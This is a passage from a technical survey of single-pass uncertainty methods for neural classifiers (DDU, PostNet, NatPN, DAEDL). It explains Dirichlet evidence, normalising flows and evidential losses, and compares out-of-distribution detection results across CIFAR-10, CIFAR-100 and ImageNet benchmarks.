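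The assumption fails if a class forms separate clusters. Suppose that half of a class's features lie around −3 and half around 3, each with variance 1. A single Gaussian fitted to them has mean 0 and variance 10. Its density is 0.13 at 0, where there are almost no examples, and 0.08 at the centre of each cluster. DDU would therefore rate an input near 0 as more familiar than a typical member of the class. A more flexible density could avoid this error, but it would require training another model.

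A large number of features causes difficulty even with a large dataset. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, but a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, so a full covariance matrix for a single class again lacks variance in many directions. This may have contributed to a weak result in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, which used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On OOD images similar to the ImageNet classes, DDU had an AUROC of 0.681, compared with 0.777 for the ordinary network. On less similar images, DDU was slightly ahead, with 0.798 against 0.779. A shortage of examples does not always lead to a weak result, because Mukhoti and colleagues found that DDU beat an ensemble of three ResNet-50s at detecting ImageNet-O images.

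Even an accurate density does not change DDU's prediction. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that DDU identifies an input as in- or out-of-distribution but still returns ordinary softmax probabilities. SNGP lowers its confidence when the variance is high, whereas DDU can assign a class 99% probability on an unfamiliar input, and a program that reads only the probabilities will miss the low density. The density also does not show which other answers are plausible. Gillis and Trappenberg list this as a limit of deterministic methods, which cannot represent epistemic uncertainty with several separate peaks. If an ensemble's members split between two diagnoses, a doctor can see both, whereas a low density shows only that the case is unusual.

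## PostNet and NatPN: Bayesian posteriors from normalising-flow densities

Unlike DDU, PostNet and NatPN make their class probabilities depend on the feature density. They convert the density into a number of pseudo-observations, called evidence, and use it to update a Bayesian prior. Where the density is close to zero, the evidence is too, and the class probabilities stay close to the prior, which gives every class the same probability.

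Both methods belong to evidential deep learning, a family of methods in which one network outputs a probability distribution over the class probabilities themselves.

### The Dirichlet distribution

Suppose one coin has landed heads in 1 of 2 tosses and another in 500 of 1,000. Both results suggest a probability of one half, but the estimate for the second coin is much more reliable. A single list of class probabilities cannot express this difference, whereas a Dirichlet distribution can. It gives a density to every possible list p of C class probabilities:

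Dir(p; α) = [Γ(α₀) / Π_c Γ(α_c)] · Π_c p_c^(α_c − 1), where α₀ = Σ_c α_c

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The mean of p_c is α_c/α₀, and its variance is α_c(α₀ − α_c) / (α₀²(α₀ + 1)). The ratios between the parameters therefore determine the average class probabilities, and the sum of the parameters, α₀, determines how tightly the distribution clusters around that average. If every parameter is 1, all lists of class probabilities are equally likely.

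If a Dirichlet prior has parameters of 1 and we then observe n_c labels of each class c, the posterior is a Dirichlet with parameters 1 + n_c. A coin that lands heads once in 2 tosses gets (2, 2), and a coin that lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses gets (501, 501). The mean probability of heads is 0.5 in both cases, but the standard deviation is 0.22 after 2 tosses and 0.016 after 1,000.

### Prior networks

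A classifier needs a different Dirichlet for each input. In prior networks, which Malinin and Gales introduced in 2018, the network outputs the Dirichlet's parameters directly, so one forward pass gives both the class probabilities and their uncertainty. Training is difficult because each example has a single label, which does not determine a whole Dirichlet. Prior networks therefore use fixed target parameters. For an ordinary example, the target is a large number, such as 100, for the correct class and 1 for the others. For an OOD example, the target is 1 for every class, so the developer has to supply OOD examples for training.

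Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), who introduced PostNet in *Posterior Network*, argue that no set of OOD examples can represent everything a model might meet, so a prior network trained with such examples can still output large Dirichlet parameters for other unfamiliar inputs. They trained prior networks on MNIST with two different sets of OOD examples and compared them with PostNet, which uses none.

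The table gives AUC-PR with α₀ as the score. The PostNet and NatPN papers report AUC-PR on a scale from 0 to 100 and treat familiar inputs as the positive class. KMNIST contains Japanese characters. The unscaled images have pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1.

| Model | OOD examples in training | KMNIST | FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network | Uniform noise | 53.8 | 72.2 | 9.0 |
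| Prior network | FashionMNIST | 78.1 | 100.0 | 87.5 |
| PostNet | None | 94.6 | 97.2 | 100.0 |

Training on FashionMNIST made detection of FashionMNIST perfect but improved detection of Japanese characters much less. After training on noise, the prior network made highly certain predictions for images with pixel values far outside the valid range.

### How a normalising flow computes a density

PostNet trains without OOD examples, so it needs a quantity that decreases away from the training data without examples of where it should be low. A probability density has this property because it must integrate to one, so if training raises it around the data, it has to be low elsewhere. Normalising flows can represent densities with complicated shapes that still integrate to exactly one.

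A flow is an invertible function g that maps a feature vector z to a point in a space with a simple density, usually a standard normal. The density at z is

p(z) = p_base(g(z)) · |det ∂g(z)/∂z|

The determinant measures how much g expands a small volume around z. For g(z) = 2z in one dimension, it is 2 everywhere, and the resulting distribution is half as wide as the standard normal, with the same total probability. Its density is 2 × 0.40 = 0.80 at z = 0 and 2 × 0.054 = 0.11 at z = 1, compared with 0.40 and 0.24 for the standard normal.

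PostNet's standard version uses radial flows, which expand or contract space around a trainable centre z₀:

g(z) = z + b (z − z₀) / (a + r), where r = ‖z − z₀‖

The trainable parameters a and b must satisfy a > 0 and b > −a for g to be invertible. In one dimension the determinant is 1 + ab/(a + r)². With z₀ = 0, a = 1 and b = 3, the determinant is 4 at the centre, so the density there rises from 0.40 to 1.60. At z = 2, the density falls from 0.054 to 0.0002. A negative b lowers the density around the centre.

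One such layer can only sharpen or flatten the density around a single point, so PostNet stacks several, each with its own centre, and multiplies their determinants. The default is six layers on six-dimensional features. These layers add 80 parameters per class, which is negligible compared with the 138 million that Charpentier and colleagues give for VGG16.

### PostNet: evidence from class densities

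PostNet has one flow per class. For each input, it does the following:

1. An encoder, which is the feature extractor, maps the input to a short feature vector z.
2. The flow for each class c computes the density p(z | c).
3. The evidence for class c is N_c · p(z | c), where N_c is the number of training examples of that class.
4. The Dirichlet parameter is α_c = 1 + N_c · p(z | c).

The 1 is the prior, and the evidence replaces the observed counts in the coin example. Suppose there are three classes with 1,000 training examples each.

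| Densities | Dirichlet parameters | Mean class probabilities | Standard deviation for class 1 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.001, 0 | 51, 2, 1 | 94%, 4%, 2% | 0.03 | Familiar and clear |
| 0.025, 0.025, 0 | 26, 26, 1 | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.07 | Familiar but ambiguous |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.24 | Unfamiliar |

The total evidence is 51 for the clear input, 50 for the ambiguous input and zero for the unfamiliar one, so it measures familiarity separately from ambiguity.

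If n is the total evidence and P(c | z) is the share belonging to class c, the mean probability is

p̄_c = [n/(n + C)] · P(c | z) + [C/(n + C)] · (1/C)

Liu and colleagues derived a worst-case optimal prediction of this same form, a blend of the learned prediction and a uniform one. PostNet estimates the chance that the input lies inside the training domain as n/(n + C). For the clear input in the example, this is 51/54, or 94%.

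The prior also has more weight when there are more classes. With three classes, evidence of 50 for one class and zero for the rest gives that class a probability of 96%. With 100 classes, the prior amounts to 100 pseudo-observations, and the same evidence gives only 34%. Adding 1 to the evidence for every class doesn't change which class has the most, so the prior does not by itself explain PostNet's low accuracy on CIFAR-100 in later tests.

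Charpentier and colleagues describe N_c as a certainty budget, because the evidence for a class integrates to N_c over the whole feature space. This doesn't limit the evidence at any single point. If the encoder halves all six feature coordinates, the density rises by a factor of 2⁶ = 64, and an evidence of 50 becomes 3,200 without any new data. Batch normalisation after the encoder fixes the overall spread of the features, but each class can still contract into a tighter cluster.

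### The Bayesian loss

PostNet trains the encoder and the flows together. For an example with true class y, the loss is

L = E[ −log p_y ] − λ · H[ Dir(α) ]

where the expectation is over class probabilities p drawn from the model's Dirichlet, and H is the entropy of that Dirichlet. Both terms have closed forms, so training needs no samples. The expected cross-entropy is ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y), where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of log Γ.

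In the clear case from the table, this term is 0.06 if class 1 is correct and 3.56 if class 2 is correct. With no evidence it is 1.50, compared with 1.10 for ordinary cross-entropy on equal probabilities. The extra 0.40 comes from the spread of the Dirichlet, so minimising the term favours concentration as well as correct predictions. The entropy term favours a more spread-out Dirichlet. Charpentier and colleagues set its weight λ to 10⁻⁵ and report that PostNet was fairly insensitive to this choice.

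### PostNet's original experiments

The Sensorless Drive dataset contains 58,509 sets of motor-current measurements in 11 classes. Charpentier and colleagues removed two classes from training and used them as OOD data. With a small three-layer network, PostNet's evidence score reached an AUC-PR of 88.7, compared with 50.6 for an ensemble of ten and 40.6 for Monte Carlo dropout. The ensemble was slightly more accurate than PostNet, at 99.4% compared with 98.0%.

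The PostNet paper also tests versions of the model with parts removed or changed. It repeats these tests on Segment, a set of 2,310 image regions in seven classes, with the class "sky" left out as OOD data.

| Version | Sensorless Drive, accuracy | Sensorless Drive, OOD AUC-PR | Segment, accuracy | Segment, OOD AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete PostNet | 98.0% | 88.7 | 96.5% | 98.1 |
| No flow | 55.4% | 31.2 | 93.1% | 35.5 |
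| Ordinary cross-entropy loss | 96.6% | 82.6 | 93.9% | 95.9 |
| Flow trained after the encoder | 98.4% | 71.8 | 93.9% | 99.9 |
| Flow trained after the encoder, no batch normalisation | 15.1% | 56.7 | 18.9% | 58.4 |

On Sensorless Drive, the version without a flow also lost much of its accuracy, so its poor detection could partly reflect failed training. Segment gives better evidence that the density is responsible for PostNet's OOD detection, because there the version without a flow still classified 93.1% of the regions correctly but its detection fell sharply. The Bayesian loss mattered much less than the flow. Training the flow on an encoder that has already been trained, as DDU does with its Gaussians, did worse than joint training on one dataset and slightly better on the other.

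The type of density also mattered on one dataset. A version with a mixture of six Gaussians per class scored 60.6 on Sensorless Drive, but on Segment it scored 97.7, almost the same as the flow version. Charpentier and colleagues found mixtures less stable to train.

The image experiments used CIFAR-10 for training and SVHN as the OOD set. The table gives results for VGG16. The class-probability score is the largest mean probability. The epistemic score is α₀ for PostNet and the prior network, and the variance between passes for dropout.

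| Method | Accuracy | Brier score × 100 | SVHN, class-probability score | SVHN, epistemic score | Unscaled SVHN, epistemic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 82.8% | 27.2 | 51.4 | 53.6 | 53.7 |
| Prior network | 64.8% | 54.7 | 53.6 | 49.4 | 24.8 |
| PostNet | 84.9% | 22.8 | 80.2 | 77.7 | 99.3 |

PostNet clearly led, but the table includes no ensemble, and the prior network had only uniform noise as OOD training data. All the accuracies are low for CIFAR-10, where the residual networks in earlier sections reached 94% to 96%. One reason may be that Charpentier and colleagues trained on only 60% of the images.

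PostNet's class probabilities also detected SVHN slightly better than its evidence did. In a comparison of four encoders, the class probabilities did better with every one, scoring 79.9 against 72.3 with a ResNet. Low evidence flattens the class probabilities, so they carry some of the same information, and they also reflect ambiguity. A separate epistemic score therefore brought no benefit for this pair of datasets.

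Charpentier and colleagues also tested a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images with 15 types of corruption at 5 levels of severity. They plotted the average α₀ relative to its value at the mildest level. PostNet's average fell the most as severity increased, while its accuracy stayed high compared with the other methods. The baselines stayed about as confident even as they made more mistakes.

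Evidence should fall when inputs are corrupted, but the plot does not show whether it fell by the right amount. The average α₀ also depends mainly on the inputs with the most evidence. If one image has an α₀ of 10,000 and nine have 50, the average is 1,045. If the nine became completely unfamiliar, each would have only the prior's α₀ of 10, and the average would fall only to 1,009.

### NatPN: one flow and a separate class prediction

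PostNet needs a flow for every class and works only for classification. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, introduced NatPN to remove both limits. Its encoder feeds two separate parts. A linear layer with a softmax predicts the class probabilities χ_c, and a single flow gives the total evidence n. The Dirichlet parameters are

α_c = 1 + n · χ_c

Evidence of 51 split between three classes in the ratio 50 : 1 : 0 gives the parameters (51, 2, 1), the same result as PostNet in the clear case. For an unfamiliar input, the softmax may still give one class a probability of almost 100%, but if the evidence is 0.03, the parameters are (1.03, 1, 1) and the leading class gets 34%.

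The evidence is n = N_H · p(z), where the budget N_H is no longer the number of training examples. Densities become extremely small in high dimensions. For a standard normal in H dimensions, the average density at its own samples is (4π)^(−H/2), which is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ for H = 16. Charpentier and colleagues therefore chose budgets that grow exponentially with H. The largest is (4π)^(H/2), or about 620 million for H = 16. It gives samples from the standard normal an average evidence of one. Results still depend on the feature dimension and pretraining.

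The extension to other tasks uses the exponential family, a group of distributions that includes the categorical, normal and Poisson distributions. For each member there is a matching prior that a Bayesian update changes in the same simple way. The update takes a weighted average of two summaries of the data, one from the prior and one from the observations:

χ_post = (n_prior · χ_prior + n · χ) / (n_prior + n)

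For counts, which follow a Poisson distribution, χ is the average count. Suppose the network predicts 40 bicycle rentals in an hour with evidence of 19, and the prior has a mean of 1 and a weight of 1. The posterior mean is (1 + 19 × 40)/20, or about 38, and the standard deviation of the underlying rate is 1.4. With evidence of 1, the mean drops to 20.5 and the standard deviation rises to 3.2. With no evidence, the mean is 1, the same as the prior's. For regression, χ contains the average target and the average squared target, which give a mean and a variance.

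Several NatPN models can also form an ensemble, called NatPE, which adds up its members' evidence. A member that assigns little evidence to an input therefore has little influence on the prediction. But the members are trained on the same data, so the sum counts each observation several times.

### Inputs far from the data

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 1 far from the data. Charpentier and colleagues prove nearly the opposite for NatPN. If an input x grows by a factor δ, then for almost every x, the evidence approaches zero as δ goes to infinity, and the prediction returns to the prior. The theorem assumes:

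- an encoder made of linear layers and ReLU activations;
- linearly independent rows in the matrix V that describes the encoder in each of its linear regions;
- a density with bounded derivatives.

The proof begins like the one by Hein and colleagues. As δ grows, the point δx eventually enters one linear region and stays there, so its features are δVx + a for a fixed vector a. Because the rows of V are independent, Vx is non-zero for almost every x, and the features move along a straight line to infinity. A density that has a finite integral along this line and bounded derivatives must fall to zero. For Gaussian mixtures and radial flows, Charpentier and colleagues prove directly that the density tends to zero at infinity.

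The theorem only covers features that go to infinity, and an OOD input need not have such features. In the earlier example, the extractor keeps x₁ and discards x₂. If we fit a standard normal density to x₁, all the theorem's assumptions hold, since V has the single row (1, 0). Scaling up the input (1, 1000) makes its feature grow and its evidence vanish. But before scaling, the feature of (1, 1000) is 1, so NatPN gives it exactly as much evidence as (1, 0), an ordinary training point.

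The same can happen in a real encoder. An encoder that maps the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to 16 features has, within each linear region, at least 3,056 independent directions in which the image can change without changing the features. NatPN places no bi-Lipschitz constraint on the encoder to limit such losses. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that NatPN's notion of OOD therefore depends on the task. A model trained to recognise shapes, for example, will probably miss a change of colour.

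Pixel values also have limits, so the theorem's closest practical test is unscaled images, whose values are up to 255 times too large.

### NatPN's results

Charpentier and colleagues used a network with eight convolutional layers on CIFAR-10. CelebA is a dataset of celebrity faces. The dropout and ensemble baselines each use five forward passes. The last three columns give AUC-PR for the epistemic scores.

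| Method | Accuracy | Brier score × 100 | SVHN | CelebA | Unscaled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 88.2% | 19.6 | 73.1 | 71.0 | 49.7 |
| Ensemble | 90.0% | 17.3 | 82.5 | 74.2 | 89.2 |
| PostNet | 88.0% | 20.2 | 79.2 | 75.8 | 92.3 |
| NatPN | 87.9% | 20.0 | 77.8 | 76.9 | 94.9 |
| NatPE | 89.2% | 17.4 | 83.2 | 82.1 | 98.9 |

NatPN used one flow instead of PostNet's ten and performed about as well. Neither matched the ordinary ensemble in accuracy, Brier score or detection of SVHN. NatPN's lead over the ensemble on CelebA was smaller than its reported variation of 3.4 between runs. On Sensorless Drive, PostNet scored 92.6 at detecting the left-out classes, compared with 79.5 for NatPN and 32.6 for the ensemble. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, NatPN's average evidence fell faster than the baselines' confidence, as PostNet's had.

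For regression and counts, Charpentier and colleagues removed the date, month and season from the inputs of a bicycle-sharing dataset and trained models on the summer data. They then tested whether the models' uncertainty was higher on data from other seasons.

| Model | Prediction error (rentals) | Winter, AUC-PR | Spring, AUC-PR | Autumn, AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, normal | 48.0 | 42.5 | 21.3 | 22.0 |
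| NatPN, normal | 49.9 | 55.0 | 23.3 | 27.8 |
| Ensemble, Poisson | 48.2 | 83.9 | 34.2 | 41.3 |
| NatPN, Poisson | 51.8 | 85.2 | 37.0 | 42.7 |

NatPN had the higher mean in every season, but its margins with the Poisson distribution were within the variation between runs. The Poisson distribution improved detection but made calibration much worse. NatPN's calibration error, a summed gap between predicted and observed percentiles, rose from 1.95 to 31.0. Hourly rentals probably vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, since its variance must equal its mean.

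NatPN also estimated the distance to every pixel in photographs of rooms. Its error was 29.7 cm, compared with 28.9 cm for evidential regression, another single-pass method, and 47.0 cm for dropout. With street scenes as OOD data, NatPN's AUC-PR was 93.2, compared with 62.7 for evidential regression and 84.9 for dropout. The comparison used one training run per method and did not include an ensemble.

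### Whether evidence measures epistemic uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as a model sees more data. It does in the coin example, because the parameters are counts of real tosses. PostNet and NatPN learn how much evidence to assign during training, so the amount depends on the loss function.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, work out the answer for a wide class of evidential losses that includes PostNet's. Let η be the true class probabilities for an input. The expected loss is then

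E[L] = λ · KL( Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1 + η/λ) ) + constant

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is lowest when the two distributions are equal, so the best parameters are α = 1 + η/λ, which do not depend on the number of training examples. If the true probabilities are 90% and 10% and λ is 0.01, the loss is lowest at the parameters (91, 11), as if the model had seen 100 labels for this input. PostNet's λ of 10⁻⁵ sets the target at 100,000 pseudo-observations for every familiar input, although its CIFAR-10 experiments used only 36,000 training images in total.

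Shen and colleagues also trained evidential models on samples of increasing size. Test accuracy rose, but mutual information, their measure of epistemic uncertainty, stayed almost constant. Epistemic uncertainty should fall with more data, as it did in Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments, both for DDU's density and for ensembles.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, had earlier reached a similar conclusion for a single coin. They required that uncertainty fall with more tosses and vanish in the limit. Without an entropy term, the best prediction puts all its weight on one value of the coin's probability, even after a few tosses. Because the loss is convex, predicting the average probability never gives a higher loss than spreading predictions around it. With an entropy term, they argued, too small a λ still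 gives complete certainty and too large a λ never allows it.

Shen and colleagues point out an error in these proofs, which take the entropy of complete certainty to be 0 when it is minus infinity. With the correct value, the loss is infinite at complete certainty for any positive λ and is lowest at the fixed spread given above. The result for the loss without an entropy term needs only convexity, so it still holds.

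The simulation by Bengs and colleagues is also inconclusive. Their entropies fall steadily with more tosses and depend almost entirely on the ratio of tosses to λ. For a fair coin, the entropy is 8.189 bits with 100 tosses and λ = 1, and 8.190 bits with 1,000 tosses and λ = 10. A penalty applied once to the whole dataset would produce this pattern, but PostNet's loss applies the penalty to every example. Bengs and colleagues suggest making λ smaller as the dataset grows. Setting λ = 1/N for N examples would give the correct target for a single coin, but for images it would give every picture the whole training set as its evidence.

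In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) compare evidential uncertainty with a reference distribution. According to Shen and colleagues, the comparison shows that the two are inconsistent.

Despite its Bayesian derivation, the evidence that PostNet and NatPN compute from their flows is not a count of relevant observations. PostNet multiplies its density by N_c, so doubling the data would double the evidence if the density stayed the same. But the target would not change, so the loss would favour halving the density. NatPN's exponential budgets do not depend on the amount of data.

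The result by Shen and colleagues concerns inputs from the training distribution and does not constrain the evidence elsewhere. In density-based models, the evidence decreases far from the data because the density must integrate to one, and NatPN's theorem does not depend on the loss. Evidence can therefore still rank inputs by familiarity despite the criticism, and Shen and colleagues accept evidential methods as efficient OOD detectors.

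They also object that the aleatoric uncertainty depends on λ, but the effect is small at the usual settings. For a fair coin, whose true entropy is 1 bit, the expected entropy under the target Dirichlet is 0.80 bits with λ = 1 and 0.99 bits with λ = 0.01.

In practice, the density may not improve OOD detection on images. Shen and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and averaged AUROC over four OOD sets, including SVHN and corrupted images. PostNet and NatPN had no clear advantage over Belief Matching, which uses an equivalent loss but lets the network output the parameters directly. Shen and colleagues also found that the density models could perform poorly even with a moderate number of feature dimensions. PostNet's ablation had shown a large benefit from the flow, but on tabular data with left-out classes. The evidence for flows is therefore stronger for tabular data and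 for inputs far outside the normal range than for natural images.

Shen and colleagues attribute the fault to using a single network with fixed weights, which leaves out uncertainty about the model itself. To fix this, they train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The evidential network still needs only one forward pass, but training again requires several networks. Its uncertainty fell as the training set grew, and it was among the best methods in their tests, especially on CIFAR-100.

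### Density-aware evidential learning

Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, combine an evidential network with DDU's density. They argue that PostNet and NatPN rely too heavily on the density, which is a weakness when the features are poor. Their method, DAEDL, trains a spectrally normalised network to output logits f_c, then fits one Gaussian per class to the features. It rescales the log density to a number s between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the training data, and computes

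α_c = exp( s · f_c )

If the logits are 5, 1 and 0 and s = 1, the parameters are 148, 2.7 and 1, and the leading class has a probability of 98%. With s = 0.5, its probability is 82%, and with s = 0, all the parameters are 1 and the classes are equally probable. The class probabilities are those of a softmax with a temperature of 1/s, so each input has its own temperature, as in SNGP. Any input with a lower density than every training example gets s = 0, so the method cannot rank such inputs.

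DAEDL also drops the prior of 1. In Yoon and Kim's example of three classes with evidence 1, 0 and 0, the prior reduces the leading class's probability to 50%, even if the input is a typical member of that class.

With VGG16 on CIFAR-10, DAEDL reached 91.1% accuracy and an AUC-PR of 85.5 against SVHN, compared with 84.9% and 77.7 for PostNet. Yoon and Kim took the PostNet figures from the original paper instead of retraining the model. They trained DAEDL with a learning-rate schedule, which the PostNet experiments did not use, so part of the difference may come from training.

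The ablation is a fairer test of what the density adds. The exponential parameters alone raised accuracy from 83.6% to 88.6%, but raised the SVHN score only from 79.1 to 80.5. Adding the density raised the SVHN score to 85.0. When the network already had spectral normalisation, the density added only about one point.

Yoon and Kim prove that DAEDL's uncertainty grows with distance from the training inputs, but only for an encoder made of residual blocks. VGG16 has none, so the guarantee does not cover their CIFAR-10 model. DAEDL also does not resolve the criticism of evidential losses, because it trains with a close variant of a loss that Shen and colleagues analyse, and its formula does not include the number of training examples. Its density makes the prediction more cautious on unfamiliar inputs, but its parameters, like PostNet's, are not counts of observations.

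## Out-of-distribution detection compared

DDU has the strongest OOD results of the single-pass methods on CIFAR-10, where it roughly matches an ensemble. On ImageNet, it did better than an ordinary softmax network on some OOD sets and worse on others. DUE also did well on CIFAR-10, but in a separate experiment with a different training recipe.

The table gives the main results as AUROC, and the number after each ensemble result is the number of networks in the ensemble. Mukhoti and colleagues tested their own method, DDU, and van Amersfoort and colleagues tested theirs, DUE. Hofman and colleagues, who invented none of these methods, compared them in a benchmark of 23. They call OOD images "near" if they resemble the training classes and "far" if they do not. Figures from different experiments are not directly comparable.

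| Setting | OOD images | DUQ | SNGP | DUE | DDU | PostNet | One softmax network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukhoti and colleagues: Wide-ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10, 25 runs | SVHN | 0.937 | 0.940 | – | 0.979 | – | 0.944 | 0.977 (5) |
| Same | CIFAR-100 | 0.859 | 0.911 | – | 0.913 | – | 0.894 | 0.921 (5) |
| Same | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.868 | 0.900 | – | 0.911 | – | 0.884 | 0.901 (5) |
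| Mukhoti and colleagues: Wide-ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100, 25 runs | SVHN | – | 0.857 | – | 0.875 | – | 0.774 | 0.795 (5) |
| Same | Tiny-ImageNet | – | 0.789 | – | 0.831 | – | 0.815 | 0.830 (5) |
| Mukhoti and colleagues: ResNet-50, ImageNet | ImageNet-O | – | – | – | 0.594 | – | 0.507 | 0.512 (3) |
| van Amersfoort and colleagues: Wide-ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10, 5 runs | SVHN | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.958 | – | – | 0.932 | 0.967 (5) |
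| Hofman and colleagues: ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 3 runs | Near: CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.847 | – | 0.899 | 0.837 | 0.872 | 0.901 (10) |
| Same | Far: mean of four sets | 0.902 | 0.884 | – | 0.935 | 0.887 | 0.912 | 0.928 (10) |
| Hofman and colleagues: ResNet-50, ImageNet, 3 runs | Near: mean of two sets | – | 0.752 | – | 0.681 | 0.547 | 0.777 | 0.783 (10) |
| Same | Far: mean of two sets | – | 0.767 | – | 0.798 | 0.564 | 0.779 | 0.820 (10) |

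The ensemble's score is predictive entropy in the first two groups' experiments and mutual information in the benchmark.

### What the DDU paper holds constant

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues trained every method with the same type of network and on the same images, none of them OOD. Accuracy was 96.0% for DDU, SNGP and the softmax network, 94.6% for DUQ and 96.6% for the ensemble, so DDU's better detection did not come with lower accuracy than the softmax network's. On SVHN, DDU beat the softmax network by 0.034, far more than the reported variation of 0.002 for DDU and 0.004 for softmax. DDU's lead over the ensemble was 0.001, which is too small to matter.

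The training recipe differed between methods. The softmax networks trained for 350 epochs, while SNGP and DUQ used SNGP's recipe with settings from their original papers.

The uncertainty scores differed too, which matters most for SNGP. Mukhoti and colleagues sampled its softmax outputs and took the entropy of the average. Liu and colleagues had obtained 0.984 from SNGP's Dempster–Shafer score, with the same type of network and the same datasets. Their ordinary network did about as well as the one in the DDU paper, so an easier test probably doesn't explain the higher SNGP result. DDU beat SNGP's entropy score, but it may not beat SNGP's best score.

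The comparison with the ensemble also depends on which uncertainty score the ensemble uses. On CIFAR-100 images, the ensemble led DDU by 0.008 with predictive entropy, but the two tied at 0.913 with mutual information.

### Why DUE and DDU cannot be ranked

DDU scored 0.979 and DUE scored 0.958 with the same type of network and the same pair of datasets, but this does not establish that DDU is better, because the baselines also differ between the two experiments. The ordinary network scored 0.944 in the DDU paper and 0.932 in the DUE paper, and the ensemble scored 0.977 and 0.967. About half of the gap between DDU and DUE therefore also appears in models that use neither method.

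Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with dropout, lowered the learning rate on a different schedule, and also applied spectral normalisation to the batch normalisation layers. DDU's networks had other changes, such as averaged shortcuts and leaky ReLUs. The two tables therefore don't show how much of the gap comes from these choices and how much from replacing a Gaussian process with a density.

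Subtracting the baselines does not solve the problem. DDU improved on its ordinary network by 0.034 and DUE by 0.026, a difference of 0.008. DUE's improvement alone has a standard error of about 0.009, because it is based on five runs. Subtracting the baselines also assumes that a better training recipe would help both methods equally, and neither paper tests this.

The evidence within the DUE paper is clearer. DUE beat both SNGP and DUQ by 0.018, more than twice the standard error of either difference. It trailed the ensemble by 0.009, which is within the uncertainty. Its accuracy was 95.6%, compared with 96.2% for the ordinary network and 96.6% for the ensemble. Neither Mukhoti and colleagues nor Hofman and colleagues tested DUE, so this result still needs independent confirmation, as well as a test on harder OOD images.

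Rankings can easily change between papers. DUQ scored almost the same in the DDU paper (0.937) and the DUE paper (0.940), but it ranked below the ordinary network in the first and above it in the second because the ordinary network's score changed.

Image preprocessing can affect the results. Van Amersfoort and colleagues stress that SVHN images must go through the same preprocessing as CIFAR-10 images, since an image's source dataset is unknown in deployment.

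### Why PostNet's original scores do not fit the table

Charpentier and colleagues trained PostNet with VGG16 on only 60% of the images and reported AUC-PR. AUC-PR cannot be converted into AUROC without the individual scores, and its value depends on which class counts as positive.

The standard test sets contain 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 26,032 SVHN images. A random score would have an AUC-PR of about 0.28 if CIFAR-10 is the positive class and 0.72 if SVHN is, but its AUROC would be 0.5 in both cases. PostNet's original AUC-PR of 77.7 out of 100 on SVHN, with familiar images as the positive class, is much better than guessing, but it can't be compared with DDU's AUROC of 0.979. The benchmark by Hofman and colleagues allows a fairer comparison because it gives AUROC for both methods with the same ResNet-18. DDU scored 0.062 higher than PostNet on near images and 0.048 higher on far ones.

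### Near and far images

CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet resemble CIFAR-10 much more than house numbers do. Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, includes cats and frogs, which are also CIFAR-10 classes. Treating such pictures as in-distribution is arguably right, but it counts as an error in AUROC, so a perfect AUROC is not a sensible goal for CIFAR-10 against Tiny-ImageNet.

With the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, DDU led SNGP by 0.039 on SVHN but by only 0.002 on CIFAR-100. Its lead over DUQ grew from 0.042 on SVHN to 0.054 on CIFAR-100, where DUQ scored 0.035 below the softmax network.

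Mukhoti and colleagues repeated the tests with three other networks. The table shows how far DDU's AUROC exceeded that of softmax entropy.

| Network | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.101 | 0.016 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.060 | 0.023 |
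| ResNet-110 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.066 | 0.025 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.022 | 0.033 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.008 |

In each column heading, the first dataset is the training set and the second is the OOD set. DDU was ahead in every cell. With CIFAR-100 for training, its lead was smaller on Tiny-ImageNet than on SVHN for all four networks. With CIFAR-10 for training, the pattern was mixed. DDU's lead with DenseNet-121 was larger on the harder pairs, while its lead with ResNet-50 was only about 0.01 on every pair. The size of DDU's lead therefore depends on the network as well as on how unfamiliar the images are.

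SNGP scored 0.013 to 0.028 below softmax entropy for all four architectures on the harder pair, CIFAR-100 with Tiny-ImageNet as the OOD set.

The labels "near" and "far" are also only a rough guide to difficulty. Hofman and colleagues used two near sets for ImageNet. SSB-hard contains the classes most easily confused with ImageNet's own, and NINCO contains images that its creators checked individually to exclude ImageNet objects. The ensemble scored 0.717 on SSB-hard but 0.849 on NINCO, which is higher than its scores on both far sets (0.825 on textures and 0.815 on iNaturalist's plants and animals). A low average for near images may therefore come mostly from SSB-hard.

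### Conflicting results on ImageNet

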